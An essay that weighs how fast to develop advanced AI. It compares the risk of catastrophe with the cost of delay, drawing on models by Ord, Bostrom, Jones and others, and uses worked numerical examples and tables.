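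Transition risk works differently. A newer version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high. But according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing dangerous experiments forward doesn't change their total risk. Doing them faster can increase it. If doing twice as many experiments a year made each year four times as dangerous, the total risk would roughly double, because the danger would be four times as high for half as long.

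Ord accepts that progress might lengthen the future, but says this differs from the usual argument that progress makes life better. He also points out that natural disasters pose little risk of extinction, whereas progress seems to have created larger risks. That doesn't fully answer Trammell and Aschenbrenner, since many of the state risks they have in mind are human-made. But their argument may give less support to speeding up AI. The AI catastrophe people fear most would come from building it, which is a transition risk. Building AI sooner would make the world safer only if it then reduced other dangers by enough to compensate.

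One could also favor faster progress simply because people prefer good things sooner. Ord replies that if faster progress is bad for humanity as a whole, this preference amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

### The cost of waiting and the cost of failing

Even with a fixed end, advancing by a year gains little compared with slightly improving the chance of survival. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes this argument, starting from an estimate of the lives lost to delay. If ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, each second of delay in settling them would mean more than ten trillion fewer human lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

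Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing the risk of permanent failure matters more than speed, although they appear to make speed overwhelmingly important. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste less than 1 per cent of the time available. Reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The size of the future doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the gain from lower risk.

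Ord reaches a similar result for a much shorter future. If humanity lasts a million years, a year's advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the dangers of the near future. He thinks the improvement would be much easier to achieve. So in the delay case, if we count all future generations equally, AI that simply arrives sooner adds little to the future as a whole.

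### Later is not the same as never

The ceiling case is different because humanity would never make some discoveries without AI. Suppose humanity will last a million years, a year now is worth 1, and people working without AI would soon reach a permanent ceiling worth 2 a year. With AI, every year would be worth 100.

The future with AI is worth about 100 million. Getting AI a year sooner replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 100, a gain of 99, or about a millionth of the total. If AI never arrives, the future is worth 2 million, which is 98 per cent less.

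Now let p be the extra chance that AI causes a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. Accepting that risk to get AI a year sooner is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × (100,000,000 + 99) > 100,000,000

which means that p must be less than about one in a million. If the only alternative is never having AI, the condition is

(1 − p) × 100,000,000 > 2,000,000

and any p below 98 per cent will do.

The next table repeats the calculation for a shorter future, and for a delay case in which people without AI would live at a level of 2 for a thousand years and then reach 100.

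| Choice | Largest risk worth taking, if humanity lasts a million years | If it lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI a year sooner | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| AI or never, when people alone reach 100 after 1,000 years | 0.1% | 10% |
| AI or never, when people alone stay at 2 | 98% | 98% |

The length of the future doesn't affect the last row, because a permanent ceiling lowers every year equally. It greatly affects the other two, because a delay of a given length is a smaller part of a longer future.

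The example treats humanity's end date as fixed, ignores the short time technology takes to spread, and assumes there is no risk without AI. If people without AI also faced a large chance of extinction, and AI could remove it, having AI would be worth even more. If getting AI a year sooner also made humanity end a year sooner, we would lose 1 instead of gaining 99, and no extra risk would be justified. The value of 100 is made up, and the 98 per cent depends heavily on it.

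We also don't know whether technology would hit a ceiling without AI. If the ceiling has a 10 per cent probability and the thousand-year delay has 90 per cent, never having AI would reduce the total in the million-year future by about 10 per cent on average, almost entirely because of the ceiling. Evidence that makes a ceiling twice as likely roughly doubles the estimated value of having AI, but hardly changes the estimated value of having it a year earlier.

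People who argue for acceleration often merge these two quantities. They count all the cures and wealth that the world would lose without AI as a reason to hurry, though most of that loss occurs only if AI never comes. Suppose that building AI today carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that waiting a century would lower the risk to 9 per cent. On the numbers above, building it now is worth 90 million, never building it is worth 2 million, and waiting is worth almost 91 million. Someone could therefore consistently accept a 10 per cent risk if the alternative were never having AI, and still prefer to wait a century to lower the risk by one percentage point.

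### How a delay could become permanent

Slowing AI would do much more harm if it might mean never having AI. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that human-level AI could replace the workers lost to population decline and keep innovation going, but only if people develop it before the population has shrunk too far. He thinks meeting that deadline will be quite difficult, and that policies to slow AI would make it harder.

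Hanson expects innovation to restart after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later, so on his account missing the deadline would still only delay further discovery. In the million-year example, a 500-year pause at a level of 2 would reduce the total by about 0.05 per cent. That is some 500 times the loss from a one-year delay, but tiny compared with the loss from a permanent ceiling. The pause would cause the larger loss only if it led to something irreversible, such as extinction or a lasting loss of the ability to do research.

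There is also time for a moderate delay. AI was already proving famous conjectures in 2026. If people could build human-level AI within a few years of that, a 20-year delay would end before the population peaks, even on the earlier forecast of around 2056, but a century-long delay would last well past that date.

A ban could also outlast its purpose. Bostrom's later paper on when to launch superintelligence (2026) lists ways a pause on AI could go wrong. In one, a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban, perhaps through repeated extensions. Enforcing a pause might also require a powerful system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

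If a one-year slowdown carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming permanent, that risk would add an expected loss of 9,800 units, about 100 times the loss from the one-year delay itself. But if the slowdown also lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, the expected gain would be 10,000 units, slightly more than the two losses combined. On this view, the length of a delay hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether slowing down does more to prevent a catastrophe or to prevent AI from ever arriving.

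History suggests that useful technologies are hard to suppress permanently. Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded, and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They attribute the decline of nuclear power in the United States to good substitutes. They concede that human cloning is a real counterexample, but say it has been possible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone a large advantage.

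If they are right, a pause on AI would eventually fail, and a delay would seldom be permanent. That supports their claim that AI is inevitable but weakens one argument for hurrying, since people who are certain to get AI can wait for a safer version. Maas's list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned gives some reason to doubt that AI is quite so certain.

### When AI leads somewhere else

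In the fork case, the technologies humanity ends up with might be better or worse than the ones people would have developed without AI. Ord calls a permanent improvement by a fixed proportion an enhancement. If the path with AI were worth 101 units a year instead of 100, the gain over a million years would be a million units, as much as an advance of about 10,000 years. If it were worth 99 units a year, the loss would be just as large.

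The value of having AI at all is then the difference in value between the two paths, even if people alone wouldn't have stopped at a low level of technology. Having AI a year sooner would still be worth only about a millionth of the total, unless the date affected which path humanity took. It might, if a hurried launch left a few companies or governments in charge of decisions that later generations couldn't undo.

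Ord thinks many proposed enhancements face a serious challenge because they might have happened eventually anyway. The best candidates may be those that involve lock-in, such as a moment after which the values that guide humanity stop changing. This fits the historical evidence that broad capabilities are likely to recur while particular designs vary. A world with a different kind of battery would probably be about as good as ours, but a world in which different people permanently controlled its machines might not be.

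### People who are alive now

All these calculations give future generations the same weight as people alive today. Many people care mainly about those who already exist, and on that view a delay can be as bad as a ceiling. Someone who dies in 2060 gains nothing from a cure found in 2100. Bostrom argued in 2003 that people who hold this view should put more emphasis on speed, because new medicine would have to arrive within the lifetimes of existing people to help them.

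*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this idea in a series of models. Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, and can expect to live roughly another 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everybody at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

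(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Like the 98 per cent in the earlier example, the 97 per cent compares AI with never having AI. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best waiting times:

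| Fall in the risk each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. At speeds in between, it is worth waiting as long as the risk falls faster than people die. When the risk is 20 per cent or less, another year's wait has to reduce it by at least about two percentage points. In the calculation for a million-year future, a year's wait had to reduce the risk by only one in a million.

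Those results depend on an assumption that makes delay look worse than it is. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, which is 2.5 per cent if people live another 40 years on average. But most people die old, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year would be roughly ten years instead of eight months.

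Other assumptions also change the answer. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the largest risk worth taking in the choice between AI now and never drops from 97 to about 44 per cent. It rises to about 72 per cent if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. Waiting would lead to fewer deaths if medicine improved without AI. In Bostrom's example, if people expected ageing to slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now.

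Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once engineers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before putting the system to full use, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving priority to the worst-off usually shortens the best pause, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left. It would lengthen the pause if years beyond about 70 added little to a life, but Bostrom rejects that view.

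Barnett and colleagues make a simpler case for haste on similar grounds. They argue that automating research could produce cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people now living, and might also end chronic pain and make everyone much richer. If AI is inevitable, as they believe, the main effect of hurrying is to bring these benefits to people who would otherwise die before they arrived. But they don't estimate how much haste would add to the risk of catastrophe, so we can't tell from their argument how fast to go.

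The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the models and says a full judgement would have to include other factors. Including the long-term future changes the waiting times enormously. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the risk of launching advanced AI against the background risk of other catastrophes, and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be rational for humanity. In such a model, humanity should wait as long as safety research improves its odds faster than the background risk worsens them. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is just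 under 1 per cent.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. In his first model, each year of using AI raises income by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should start using the AI.

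As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with additional consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start.

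In Jones's second model, people face a single risk when they adopt AI, and the alternative to adoption is 2 per cent growth for ever. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite income justifies only a small risk because the value of money has an upper limit. On the scale Jones uses, a year of life at today's American income is worth 6 and the best possible year is worth 7. This limit doesn't apply to living longer, so halving the death rate makes people willing to accept much more risk.

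The comparison with steady 2 per cent growth is a delay case, since people eventually become very rich without AI. Jones's formula can also be applied to a ceiling, where income without AI stays at today's level for ever. The largest risk worth taking for infinite income, with γ at 2, then doubles from about 7 to 14 per cent. This is far below the 98 per cent in the million-year example, which assumed that a year with AI would be 50 times as good as a year at the ceiling. On Jones's scale, a year at twice today's income is already worth 6.5 out of a possible 7, so a ceiling there would reduce the future's value by only about 7 per cent. A much larger loss would have to come from missing out on something besides income, such as much longer lives, better kinds of experience or a far larger population.

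When AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, from 7 to 3 per cent for infinite income with γ at 2. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life doubles the population, and society should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

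These figures treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree and might want lower limits on the risk. People with low incomes have more to gain from growth, so they should accept more risk for it than the rich, which is close to Bostrom's conclusion about the worst-off.

Jones's models don't let people wait for AI to become safer. Houlden added that option in an extension of the paper, *The AI Dilemma*. With the code corrected in August 2025, pausing came out best in some cases. People could also pay for safety directly. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending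 at least 1 per cent of national output a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. Concern for people alive today therefore supports safety research as well as speed.

### Which technologies come first

Ord's and Jones's calculations vary only the speed of progress, but people might do better by changing the order in which technologies arrive. According to *Progress studies vs longtermist EA*, this means speeding up whatever protects against catastrophe and slowing whatever makes one more likely. Its examples include making AI systems transparent enough to reveal attempts at deception and improving the rules for publishing biological research that could help someone cause harm.

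Suppose a method of making dangerous viruses will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 20, and that each year between them has a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk is almost 10 per cent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the gap would be five years and the risk about 5 per cent. Bringing only the defence forward by ten years would remove the risk. Bringing only the viruses forward by five years would raise the risk to 14 per cent.

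AI is likely to change the order of discoveries even if no one intends it to, because it should speed up some kinds of research more than others. If designing a virus mostly takes reasoning, while a vaccine needs trials and factories, AI could lengthen the delay between a new virus and its vaccine. Governments could respond by building vaccine factories in advance, or by giving defenders access to the most capable AI systems first.

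Ord points out that if advancing everything turned out to be bad, but advancing the protective parts were good, advancing the rest would be even worse than advancing everything. The best policy might then be to speed up moral and institutional progress while delaying some science and technology, an uncomfortable conclusion for people who defend progress in general.

Barnett and colleagues would reply that the order is largely fixed, but in the virus example a shift of only a few years makes a large difference. A stronger objection, from irrationalitycommunity, is that nobody can reliably tell protective research from dangerous research in advance. Early nuclear physicists might have guessed that their work could lead to explosives, but not that a single bomb would destroy a city. The two are probably easier to tell apart for technologies close to use, such as a particular vaccine or a test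 for deception in AI systems, than for basic science, whose uses nobody knows yet.
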